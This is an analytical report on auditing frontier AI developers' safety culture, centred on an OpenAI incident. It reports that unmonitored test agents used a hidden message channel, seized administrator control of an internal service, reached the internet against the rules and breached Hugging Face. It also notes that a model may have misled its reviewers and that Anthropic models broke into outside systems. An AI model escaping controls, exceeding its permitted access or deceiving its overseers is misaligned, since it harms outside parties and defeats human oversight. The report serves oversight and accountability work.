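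The researchers got better access to data as they kept asking. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. The roughly 285 transcripts it first supplied covered about 30% of the relevant activity, by its own later estimate, and the final set of about 1,300 covered more than 90%. According to Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Greenblatt later wrote that the group's understanding of the agents' aims had "shifted greatly" on the last visit. If the study had ended on schedule, it would have given a materially different account.

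To test whether the final set of transcripts was complete, METR drew 100 random messages from the agents' channel and tried to match each one to its author in the transcripts, failing for only one. An auditor could check a company's records the same way, for example by sampling engineers' trouble reports and counting how many appear on the list of incidents that management handed over.

The three reviewers had too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, even though agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them.

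### Early signals and what staff did about them

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) covers the months before the attack, a period the outsiders mostly could not cover. It dates agents' first unexpected use of a shared internal service to April 20. The table lists when people at OpenAI noticed something.

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an unapproved message channel, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | OpenAI describes no response |
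| June 27 | After an automated alert, responders traced suspicious activity to the cybersecurity test and found the message channel | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and cybersecurity tests resumed on July 7 |
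| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving internal accounts | They began stopping the test that day and found the link to Hugging Face the next |

The June 27 advice reveals the most about the organization. By then responders had a fairly accurate picture of what the agents were doing, and stopping the test would probably have had few drawbacks. OpenAI does not explain the advice, say how senior the person who gave it was, or mention a written risk acceptance. It also does not say how many similar alerts the on-call staff had handled that month. The decision looks like an ordinary misjudgment if they had correctly dismissed fifty others, but more like a habit of letting tests run if such alerts were rare.

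OpenAI adds that on July 5 the leaders of detection and response did not know about the message channel or its significance. Responders had identified the channel eight days earlier. The information seems to have stayed with the people who handled the first alert, much as warnings get lost in Westrum's bureaucratic organization, and nothing suggests that anyone suppressed it. The July 5 team worked quickly on the technical fault, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on July 6. But the agents were back on the internet by July 8, because fixing one flaw did not change their tendency to look for others.

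OpenAI described its response differently in two documents published on the same day. In the technical report, it wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response." It admitted a failing only in a blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), where it wrote "should have triggered." Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports more bluntly that OpenAI missed several signs and failed to act on them.

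### Reduced safeguards and missing monitors

OpenAI had a good reason to run the agents without the filters and standing instructions that restrain its public products. The test measures the most a model can do in a cyberattack, and a filter that blocks hacking would make a dangerous model look harmless. OpenAI later found that restoring one product's usual setup could make the agents more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside systems.

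This reasoning does not cover monitoring, because a monitor that only reads and raises alerts need not distort a test result. OpenAI already had software that read its models' written reasoning and flagged misconduct. It used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not on these tests. OpenAI says its monitoring had historically concentrated on coding rather than research, which describes the gap but gives no reason for it.

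The tests may have gone unmonitored because monitoring takes compute, the computing capacity a developer also needs to train and study its models. OpenAI has since promised to devote significantly more compute to monitoring. If someone proposed monitoring the tests and a manager preferred to use the compute elsewhere, that would be evidence of deprioritization. If nobody thought of it, the failure was a lack of foresight. The published record fits either explanation.

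OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring during the investigation to catch the kinds of behavior seen in the incident. An earlier alert would have helped only if the people who received it had acted differently from those on call on June 27.

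OpenAI does not name the team responsible for watching the tests. It promises to specify which teams must join the response to a misbehaving model and who may pause or restart the work, which suggests that staff had been unsure. The year before, OpenAI had reported that it had incident response programs across key areas and was improving its protocols for AI safety incidents, in a survey response that appears in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). That may well have been true, but a questionnaire cannot establish whether the engineer on call knows who has the authority to stop a test.

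### What OpenAI promised to change

OpenAI's plan has four parts:

- Security staff will isolate high-risk work more strictly and restrict its access to the internet, with several independent controls in place of one.
- Monitors will read the models' reasoning in all training and testing where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools.
- Researchers will train models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents.
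- Managers will set rules for when staff must escalate a concern, which teams respond, and who can stop a run or approve a restart.

The most useful promise for an auditor is that responders are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is false. On June 27 the test continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. Under the new rule, it would stop unless somebody could show that the alert was mistaken. An auditor can compare the times of alerts and pauses. Staff could evade the rule by grading alerts as less severe or calling them false too readily, so the auditor should also re-examine a sample of the alerts they dismissed.

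OpenAI also paused some training and moved staff to security and safety work, which it said significantly set back its research. These steps are better evidence of changed priorities than a written plan, though companies often make sacrifices in the weeks after a public embarrassment.

### Questions that neither report answered

A review of safety culture would have started from the same events and asked about the choices behind them:

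- How much staff time and compute did OpenAI give to monitoring its tests, and did anyone ask for more?
- Did a planned release depend on the results when staff restarted the tests on July 7, two days after discovering a serious compromise?
- Who decided on June 27 that the test could continue, who approved the July restart, and did either of them record the risk they were accepting?
- Whom did the team that noticed the problem in late May tell, and what happened to the warning?
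- Had anyone objected earlier to running such capable models without monitors?
- How did other developers supervise similar tests at the time?

OpenAI says its senior safety bodies, an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, reviewed the investigation and the remedies. It does not disclose what either body knew before July 19, which matters more for judging how the company had been making decisions.

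Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told the San Francisco news site Mission Local that it was still unclear what OpenAI had known and when. He thought the researchers had done a good job but said their report "did not really talk at all about OpenAI's organizational failures." He added that the company seemed to have "continued business as usual" despite warning signs. Jackson and Ford's main objection is that the company that built the model also chose the investigators and decided what they saw.

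The criticism is fair, but it applies to OpenAI more than to the researchers. METR and Redwood specialize in how models behave, and they published the limits of their assignment in detail. OpenAI knew from its own staff that people had seen the problem in May, but it didn't commission an outsider to publish a judgment on how they had handled it. It hired the security firm CrowdStrike through outside lawyers to help validate its findings. Companies often use that arrangement to keep such work legally privileged, so an auditor should ask early whether CrowdStrike's work will be available.

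OpenAI presents itself as having been unusually open. It spoke about the incident at a security conference, published its technical account so that other companies could learn from it, and gave METR more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. METR called this an excellent precedent. OpenAI also chose to publish the June 27 decision, which reflects poorly on it. Its report links a specific warning to a dated decision to carry on, and in that respect it is more useful for judging culture than the Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Microsoft. OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices that shaped its response and will use what it learns to make further improvements, but that statement doesn't commit it to publishing the results.

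### Why the incident fell below California's reporting threshold

California's SB 53 requires frontier AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office, testified at a legislative hearing on August 10, 2026, that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold." According to Mission Local, the law covers a limited set of incidents outside evaluations, such as dangerously deceptive behavior by a model, injury or death. The agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, and nobody was hurt. A spokesperson for the office said the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

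The law addresses very large harms. CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk* reports that the bill defines a catastrophic risk as a model's demonstrated ability to kill or injure at least 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

An evaluation should count as an incident once its effects reach another company's servers. Leaving out other evaluations makes some sense, because developers test models to provoke bad behavior and a regulator would learn little from a report each time they succeed. A threshold based on injuries also misses cases in which the safeguards failed and luck limited the damage. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts such near misses as incidents, though it notes that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. An auditor can learn almost nothing from a developer's statement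 that it has had no reportable incidents without reading the definition it used.

State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that an earlier bill of his, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. That bill would also have required annual outside audits, which SB 53 does not. OpenAI opposed the earlier bill, but its leaders have since called for SB 53 to be stronger. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has opened an investigation. Bonta can press harder for records than METR could, but a prosecutor's office looks for violations of the law, and a company can neglect safety without breaking it.

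OpenAI notified authorities in the European Union, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026). The EU's rules do not require an independent investigation after such a notice or require developers to share the lessons routinely with one another.

### Proposals for independent investigation

GovAI, an AI policy research group, recommends mandatory reporting of near misses and of incidents during training, testing and internal use. Serious enough cases would lead to an independent investigation. Developers would have to preserve specified data and plan how to fix the failures, and someone would check that they had done so. GovAI also proposes trying out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. Requirements like these would have covered the Hugging Face incident whether or not OpenAI chose to cooperate.

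METR published its own proposal for investigating incidents in July, before its researchers arrived at OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants developers to log incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. The researchers could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. They would trace the misbehavior to its origins in training and judge whether the planned remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, with a narrower one first to establish the basic facts.

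At OpenAI, the METR team could not run the main research model, and the agreement excluded the origins of the behavior and the remedies. Even if METR got everything it asks for, its investigators would mostly be explaining the model. By a root cause, METR means something like a training run that rewarded cheating. Investigators reviewing the organization would also ask why nobody noticed the cheating during training, or who noticed and let the run continue. According to The Decoder, METR has documented 44 incidents of agents acting against their users' intentions in a study covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Misbehaving agents are therefore weak evidence that OpenAI's culture is worse than its competitors', and a reviewer would have to compare how each company responds to them.

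### The case for and against a federal investigative body

In 2024, CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, proposed an independent agency to investigate AI incidents. The idea gained support after the Hugging Face attack. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* (2026) reported in September that experts were calling for a new federal investigative agency. Dozens of public interest groups urged Congress to investigate directly, according to FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*, and the advocacy group Public Citizen argued that voluntary disclosures are no substitute for congressional oversight. Cotra, who had just led a voluntary review with two colleagues, also thought the public should not have to depend on companies inviting investigators in. The bill for a cyber and AI review board that DiMolfetta described in November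 would be one way to create a permanent body.

The main argument for such a body is that it could choose its own questions. It could have begun its timeline in April and asked about budgets and deadlines. With a power to compel evidence, it could also have interviewed the on-call staff whether or not OpenAI agreed.

One argument against a review led by an agency is that it could take too long. METR published four weeks after reaching its agreement with OpenAI, while the Cyber Safety Review Board's report on Microsoft came out nine months after the intrusion. In nine months, a frontier developer may have replaced the models involved. Skill and equipment are also scarce. OpenAI had to raise METR's usage limit tenfold so that three researchers could get through the data, and an agency would need either similar help from the company it was investigating or a lot of its own compute.

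Companies might also be as guarded with an agency as they were with CISA during the Salt Typhoon response, whereas OpenAI's staff spoke freely to researchers who could not punish the company. An agency would also face political risk, as the dismissal of the Cyber Safety Review Board showed. Jackson and Ford, who are critical of the present arrangement, accept that government control has many potential pitfalls and that people disagree on how outside monitoring should work or be enforced.

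These are good reasons to keep an agency small, establish it by statute and let it hire specialists for each case, but they don't justify letting the company under investigation decide which weeks and questions the investigators may examine. A quick study of the models could come first, followed by a slower inquiry into the organization.

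## Setting up a culture audit: standard, access and independence

An auditor who starts before an incident has no stolen key or ignored alert to trace back to its causes. Managers can also influence the result before the audit begins, for instance by proposing a friendly auditor or deciding which employees the auditor may meet. The auditor and the developer should therefore agree in writing on the standard, the access and the terms of publication before the auditor asks for evidence.

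### Choosing a standard

An auditor who calls a culture inadequate has to say what an adequate one would look like. One obvious source for that standard is the developer's own safety framework, since managers can hardly object to being judged by rules they wrote. The framework is the developer's published rules on which model capabilities trigger which tests and safeguards.

AI developers can rewrite their own rules. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, describes changes to the company's framework since the previous report, including new thresholds for models that automate AI research and for models that could help develop biological and chemical weapons. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's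 early warning threshold.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a dispute over another change. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI alleged that the third version of Anthropic's framework had dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop if it could not show that the risks were under control, whatever competitors did. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. An auditor can do the job without settling this dispute, by judging each decision against the version in force on the day and finding out who proposed each change and whether a model was about to fail the old rule.

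Frameworks are also often too vague to audit. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies do not make structured, standardized safety claims that an outsider could cleanly verify or disprove.

Peer comparison gives the auditor a standard that the company cannot change, and it shows what was practical. The Cyber Safety Review Board had to rely on Microsoft's competitors to describe their own practices, but a single reviewer can examine several companies directly. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), one team assessed the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over the same four weeks. But the comparison can mislead, because the whole industry may be careless. If all four companies do too little monitoring because they are racing one another, the one that does the most will still look responsible.

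### Commitment 8 of the EU Code

A standard from outside the industry avoids that problem. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose models are capable enough to cause large-scale harm, which the Act calls systemic risk. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives these companies one way to comply. The European Commission describes the code's *Safety & Security Chapter* as relevant only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. In Commitment 8 of that chapter, signatories promise to define who is responsible for systemic risk, give those people appropriate resources, and promote a healthy risk culture.

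Measure 8.1 covers responsibility. A developer counts as complying if it makes four arrangements:

- **Oversight:** a committee of the board, or another independent body, supervises how the company manages systemic risk.
- **Ownership:** the executives who run research and products answer for the risks that their work creates.
- **Support and monitoring:** at least one other executive, who does not run research or products, keeps watch over how the company manages those risks.
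- **Assurance:** somebody such as a chief audit executive gives the board evidence on whether the controls are adequate.

An auditor can check these arrangements against an organization chart in an afternoon, but that doesn't show whether they work in practice. OpenAI's on-call staff would not have learned from a chart whether they could stop the test on June 27. A better check is to pick a few real decisions and see whether the people on the chart made them.

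Measure 8.2 covers resources, which it divides into people, money, access to information and computing power. It sets no minimum for any of them, so a company can argue that whatever it provides is appropriate. But signatories have accepted that their leaders must oversee how much computing power the risk staff get. The auditor can therefore ask for the kind of figures that were missing from the Microsoft review.

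Measure 8.3 gives seven examples of indicators of a healthy risk culture:

- Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the company's framework to staff.
- Staff can speak clearly about decisions on systemic risk and challenge them.
- Incentives and independence for risk staff "discourage excessive systemic-risk-taking."
- Anonymous surveys find that staff are "comfortable raising concerns" and know where to take them.
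- "Internal reporting channels are actively used," and managers act on the reports.
- The company reminds workers of its whistleblower policy every year.
- Nobody retaliates against workers who, with reasonable grounds, report systemic risks to the authorities.

These seven points vary a lot in value. A company can satisfy the one about its whistleblower policy with one email a year. The points about incentives and reporting channels are more informative, because there are records of who earned a bonus and what happened to a complaint. None of the seven covers what the company has given up for safety, such as a launch date, so the auditor should ask about that too.

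Commitment 8 works best as the outline of the audit. The company's framework adds specific promises, and comparison with peers shows what was feasible. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), written from the viewpoint of an imaginary developer, has a heading for each of the three measures. If a real framework lacks one of those headings, the auditor should ask where the company deals with the subject. The auditor can apply the same outline to a company that has not signed the code, but cannot call a shortfall there a broken promise. Ordinary security matters, such as protecting customers' billing data, may fall outside systemic risk and need a separate standard.

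### Who should carry out the audit

An internal audit department checks an organization's controls from within and reports to the board rather than to the managers it checks. Banks and listed companies normally have one. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, work out how AI developers could use such a department to provide the assurance in Commitment 8. They consider audits of models, the systems around the models, and governance, which includes board oversight and the power to delay a release. They rate governance audits the cheapest and least disruptive, and expect the findings to stay valid longest because reporting lines change less often than models.

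Those ratings are based on auditing practice in other industries and published research, not on trials at AI developers. A culture audit may be harder than the ratings suggest, because the auditor has to question powerful people about their own decisions. Gomez and colleagues recognize that internal auditors could struggle to stay independent at a fast-moving, founder-led company. They see advantages in having an internal chief audit executive bring in outside specialists.

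| Auditor | Main gain | Main loss |
|---|---|---|
| Internal audit department | Constant access, and fewer copies of secrets outside the company | The staff depend on the company for pay and promotion, and outsiders seldom see their reports |
| Paid outside firm | Trained staff and established methods | The company pays the bill and can hire somebody else next year |
| Non-profit | Deep knowledge of AI models, sometimes without a fee | Small staff, close social ties to the industry, and access that the company can withdraw |
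| Government body | Its own choice of questions and, where the law allows, power to compel evidence | Slower work, political pressure and more guarded interviewees |

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose several ways to limit the influence of clients' money on auditors. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between an auditor and a developer. Standard contract terms would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. The group also calls for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Some of its members work for METR, Apollo Research and other organizations that already assess AI companies, so they have an interest in more auditing, though the safeguards would also apply to them.

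A non-profit avoids some of these conflicts but has others. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research center that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would probably disqualify METR, because an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. The risk of withdrawal is the most serious problem, because auditors can't fix it through personal integrity. Social ties are harder to avoid in a field with so few experts, but an auditor can at least keep people with close friends at a company off the team that judges it.

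Government bodies have the strongest legal position. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission could begin requesting information and model access under the AI Act on August 2, 2026. Using these powers also requires enough staff. When the code appeared, the experts who had led drafting of its safety chapter urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff.

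Auditors should state how much confidence their work supports. Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels to describe this. Near the bottom of the scale, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At level 2, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's word and examine the company as a whole. At level 4, they could rule out deception by the company about anything important. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues placed the best existing work at level 1 and judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. An audit of culture needs at least level 2 because it assesses the company rather than one of its models. The report should also state that the auditor could not rule out deliberate deception.

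### What better access changes

Public documents contain a company's promises, and confidential documents can show what managers told each other about keeping those promises. Interviews help explain decisions. Access to the company's systems lets the auditor check whether the documents are complete and correctly dated.

One more level of access can change what reviewers conclude. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based solely on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had concluded that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means acting on aims that their developers did not intend. The three METR reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, rather than because of its safeguards or training.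 They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment." The internal version also contained examples, withheld from the public, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic may have had good reason to withhold the redacted passages. The company explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that some safety information could help malicious actors. A description of how its monitoring fails would be an obvious example. But a justified redaction can still leave the public with too favorable an impression. An auditor should read every withheld passage and tell readers, in general terms, whether it makes the company look better or worse. The METR reviewers could do little more than that, since they saw only what Anthropic's staff had chosen to write up.

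METR had much deeper access for its November review, including extensive non-public data. But the two reviews covered different risks, so comparing their findings cannot show how much the extra data mattered.

Even preparing records for an outsider can turn up new facts, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) shows. In July, after an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts, the company disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. An auditor who had accepted the original list would have missed the fourth incident, which is a reason to ask for the underlying records as well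 as the company's summary.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access." On November 16 the company announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out the terms. Depending on the project, the evaluators may see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. Apollo will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind and can set its own priorities within it.

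Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of partners but thinks the program falls short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors' access was very narrow. She said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, the company's internal chat system. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must bring in OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

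Limits on conversations with staff would harm a culture audit more than limits on access to models. An engineer who objected to a launch is unlikely to come forward if the company must be told first. Chat messages can also show how people reacted to a warning before they had a reason to revise their account. A company could reasonably refuse to open all of its employees' messages, but it could let the auditor choose a few channels and dates, such as the two weeks before a release. Even with unlimited access, the present program would not be a culture audit, because the four claims that Apollo will assess all concern the behavior of models, not budgets, deadlines or overruled staff.

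Giving auditors access also creates a security risk. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public AI models, and in May tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a culture auditor would hold sensitive files, including a list of the developer's unfixed flaws. Reading such material on the developer's premises and equipment is safer than taking copies away. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* similarly argues for placing evaluators inside companies, and recommends detailed public reports at least quarterly and a clear procedure for escalating problems.

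### Privilege, confidentiality and publication

In the United States, attorney-client privilege lets a company withhold confidential communications with its lawyers about legal advice, but generally not the underlying facts. Microsoft cited privilege when the Cyber Safety Review Board asked about its uncorrected blog post, and OpenAI hired CrowdStrike through outside lawyers. Even a cooperative company may refuse to show an auditor material it considers privileged, because sharing it could forfeit the protection in a later lawsuit.

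Where legal privilege limits access, the auditor should ask for records that staff created in the ordinary course of business, such as logs, repair tickets, budgets and minutes. The company should give the date, author and general subject of anything it withholds as privileged. A company could hide a pattern of failures by sending every review of a failure through its lawyers, so the auditor should count the reviews handled this way and ask when the practice began.

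Interviewees need protection from their employer. Under the terms that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The rule guards against rumor, but a request for confirmation may reveal who talked. A culture auditor should treat interviews as leads and look for documents that support them. Choosing interviewees from a full list of current and former staff also helps, as does meeting enough people that a meeting alone doesn't reveal who provided the information. Auditors should not promise complete secrecy, because a court or prosecutor may demand their notes.

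Control over publication varies even between reviews of the same company. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review or redacted any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues state that they changed none of their conclusions during publication. An unused veto still matters, because reviewers know about it while they write. For the November review, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the redacted material. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable.

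METR's November terms are a good minimum for a culture audit. The company should also have a fixed period to correct factual errors, and the auditor should be free to publish a list of the requests the company refused. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and a redacted version to the public. Signatories of the EU code already promise to give the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them, reports on their models with only the redactions that national security laws require.

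### A model information request

The auditor should send the request as soon as both sides sign the terms, and ask the company to preserve everything it covers. Two years of records will usually span several model releases. Signatories of the EU code have promised to keep track of key decisions in managing systemic risk, so they cannot easily claim that such records do not exist. But they may wait to compile them until the AI Office asks. The auditor should request originals with their editing history, because a summary may have been written after the decision it describes.

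| Records to request | What they help the auditor check |
|---|---|
| Every version of the safety framework, with the names of those who proposed and approved each change | Whether the company loosened a rule that it was about to break |
| The holders of the four responsibilities in Commitment 8, and their authority to stop work | Whether those people made the decisions that the company assigned to them |
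| Security and safety budgets and staff numbers: requested, approved and actual | Whether managers refused resources for known risks |
| Compute requested and granted for safety tests and monitoring | Whether safety work lost out to training and products |
| Bonus plans and promotion criteria for executives and for research and product leaders | Whether the company rewards speed more than care |
| Security features that customers must pay extra for | Whether pricing leaves some customers less able to protect themselves |
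| Planned and actual release dates, with the dates of safety approvals | Whether deadlines put pressure on the people giving approval |
| Known flaws, with the date of discovery, severity, owner and date of repair | Whether serious fixes waited while other work went ahead |
| Risk acceptances and other exceptions, with names, reasons and expiry dates | Whether temporary exceptions became permanent |
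| Alerts and internal warnings, including dismissed ones, and the response to each | Whether warnings reached someone who could act on them |
| Staff survey results, reports of concerns and corrections to public statements | Whether staff can speak up and the company corrects itself |

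## Checking budgets, staffing and computing power

Budgets and staff lists are an obvious place to look for an organization's priorities, because money and staff time used for one purpose can't be used for another. The Cyber Safety Review Board criticized Microsoft's security investment but published no budget or staffing figures. Reviewers of three public bodies did publish such figures, though they are easy to misread.

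### Resources at three public bodies

In a breach announced in June 2015, hackers stole data on more than 20 million people, including fingerprints and security clearance files, from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's personnel agency. After a year-long investigation, the House Oversight Committee's Republican majority staff published *The OPM Data Breach* (2016). The report's verdict, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *House Republicans Say Lack of ‘Cyber Hygiene’ Led to OPM Hack*, was "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology." The staff pointed out that OPM's inspector general had warned the agency's leaders for years.

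They also compared OPM's spending with that of other agencies. According to The Intercept's *OPM Spent Less Than Nearly All Other Federal Agencies on Cybersecurity* (2016), OPM spent $2 million on preventing attacks in 2015, while the Department of Agriculture spent $39 million. Only the Small Business Administration spent as little on prevention. eWeek, citing the report, puts OPM's broader cybersecurity spending at $7 million in each of three fiscal years, near the bottom of all federal agencies.

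The comparison with Agriculture is weak because that department is many times larger than OPM, and much of the gap in spending would disappear if measured per employee. A fairer comparison would be between spending and the sensitivity of the data a thief could take. OPM looks bad by that standard, since few agencies held anything as sensitive. It also kept spending the same $7 million a year despite repeated warnings from its inspector general.

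The committee's senior Democrat, Elijah Cummings, objected that the report failed to account for the contractors who handled some of OPM's security. eWeek doubted that OPM would have received much more money if it had asked. The investigators were part of Congress, which would have had to approve any increase. To assign responsibility fairly, an auditor would need to know what OPM's security staff requested, what its director passed on and what Congress granted.

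In May 2021, Ireland's health service, the HSE, lost access to all its computer systems because of ransomware, which locks an organization's files so that criminals can demand payment. PwC's *Conti cyber attack on the HSE* (2021) counted about 15 full-time security staff, two of them students, for a service with 130,000 workers and 70,000 devices. The count is approximate because PwC took it from interviews and an internal planning document. PwC also judged that these staff lacked the experience their jobs required.

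No senior person at the HSE was responsible for cybersecurity as a whole. The head of IT had held the post on an interim basis since 2018 and had little practical authority over the hospitals and other bodies that shared the network. The HSE had rated cyber risk as high since early 2019, and its risk register put the likelihood at 75%. The Irish Post's *Independent report finds there was no one responsible for cybersecurity in HSE* adds that the shortage of resources was known. The HSE's managers had rated the risk as likely but had only a tiny team to deal with it, which is good evidence that they gave cybersecurity low priority.

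The HSE planned to spend €202 million on IT in 2021, a little over 0.9% of its total budget of nearly €22 billion. PwC did not give a separate figure for security. Staff accounts of how the money was used are more useful than the total. Many staff complained that the HSE funded new projects and features instead of maintaining the underlying systems. For example, many computers still ran Windows 7, an old version with known weaknesses, because the national system for medical images had to be upgraded before those computers could move to Windows 10.

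The British Library suffered a ransomware attack in October 2023 and published its own review, *Learning lessons from the cyber-attack* (2024). New regulations in 2013 required the Library to collect digital publications as well as printed ones. It paid for part of this from its core funds, and as a result it kept some old software longer than it had intended. By 2022 its systems no longer met the standard for a security certificate it had obtained in 2019.

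In 2020, the Library introduced multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, for its cloud services. It left out its on-site servers for reasons of "practicality, cost and impact on ongoing Library programmes." It thinks the omission probably helped the attackers get in. The *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, likewise attributes the attack's escalation to an administrator account without this protection.

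*The British Library hack is a warning for all academic libraries* (Bowie, 2024) presents the attack as a symptom of an under-resourced technical team and the outsourcing of key systems. The Library's account partly supports this. Its technology department was overstretched, and it used more outside suppliers partly because it lacked staff and skills. The first unauthorized access that investigators detected was on a server the Library had installed for outside partners and its own administrators.

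The Library had already started to address the problem before the attack, but had not finished the work. Its board approved a replacement for the main library software in 2022, and the Library had bought new equipment. An auditor who looked only at approved spending in September 2023 would have formed too favorable a view.

PwC worked for the HSE's board, and the Library reviewed itself. Publicly funded organizations have some incentive to blame failures on a lack of money, because that supports requests for more funding and spares individual managers. An auditor should give more weight to specific choices, such as leaving servers out of a security upgrade, than to a general claim that resources were short.

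### Why total spending misleads

Spending usually rises after a breach. The HSE expected its IT operating budget to grow 71%, from €82 million in 2021 to €140 million in 2022. Microsoft publicized its hiring of security engineers after the 2023 intrusion. A company that has recently had a public failure may therefore look more committed to security than one that has not. Auditors should ask for several years of figures and mark the dates of known incidents on them.

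Some security spending also comes from other budgets. PwC warned that it would be hard to separate the HSE's security investment from its general IT spending, and gave the upgrade to Windows 10 as an example. The same problem applies to OPM's contractors. A company can make its security budget look larger by including general IT costs, or smaller by buying protection as part of a cloud contract, without changing how well it is protected.

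A spending total also doesn't show how well an organization used the money. The HSE relied on a single antivirus product, but the first computer the attackers infected had not received an antivirus update for more than a year. The Intercept cites an analysis by the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, which found that federal agencies had spent more on cybersecurity without curbing breaches. This doesn't prove that the agencies wasted the money, because attacks may have been increasing too.

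### Better measures

Auditors can learn more from four comparisons:

| Measure | What to compare | How a company can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Requests refused | The share of security requests that managers refused or cut, and the same share for product teams | Discourage staff from asking in writing |
| Posts left vacant | How long approved security posts stay open, and how long other technical posts do | Cancel the posts or hire beginners |
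| Money promised and spent | The announced sum, the approved budget, and what staff have bought and put into use | Count signed contracts as finished work |
| Growth relative to the business | Security staff as a share of all technical staff, year by year | Give existing staff new job titles |

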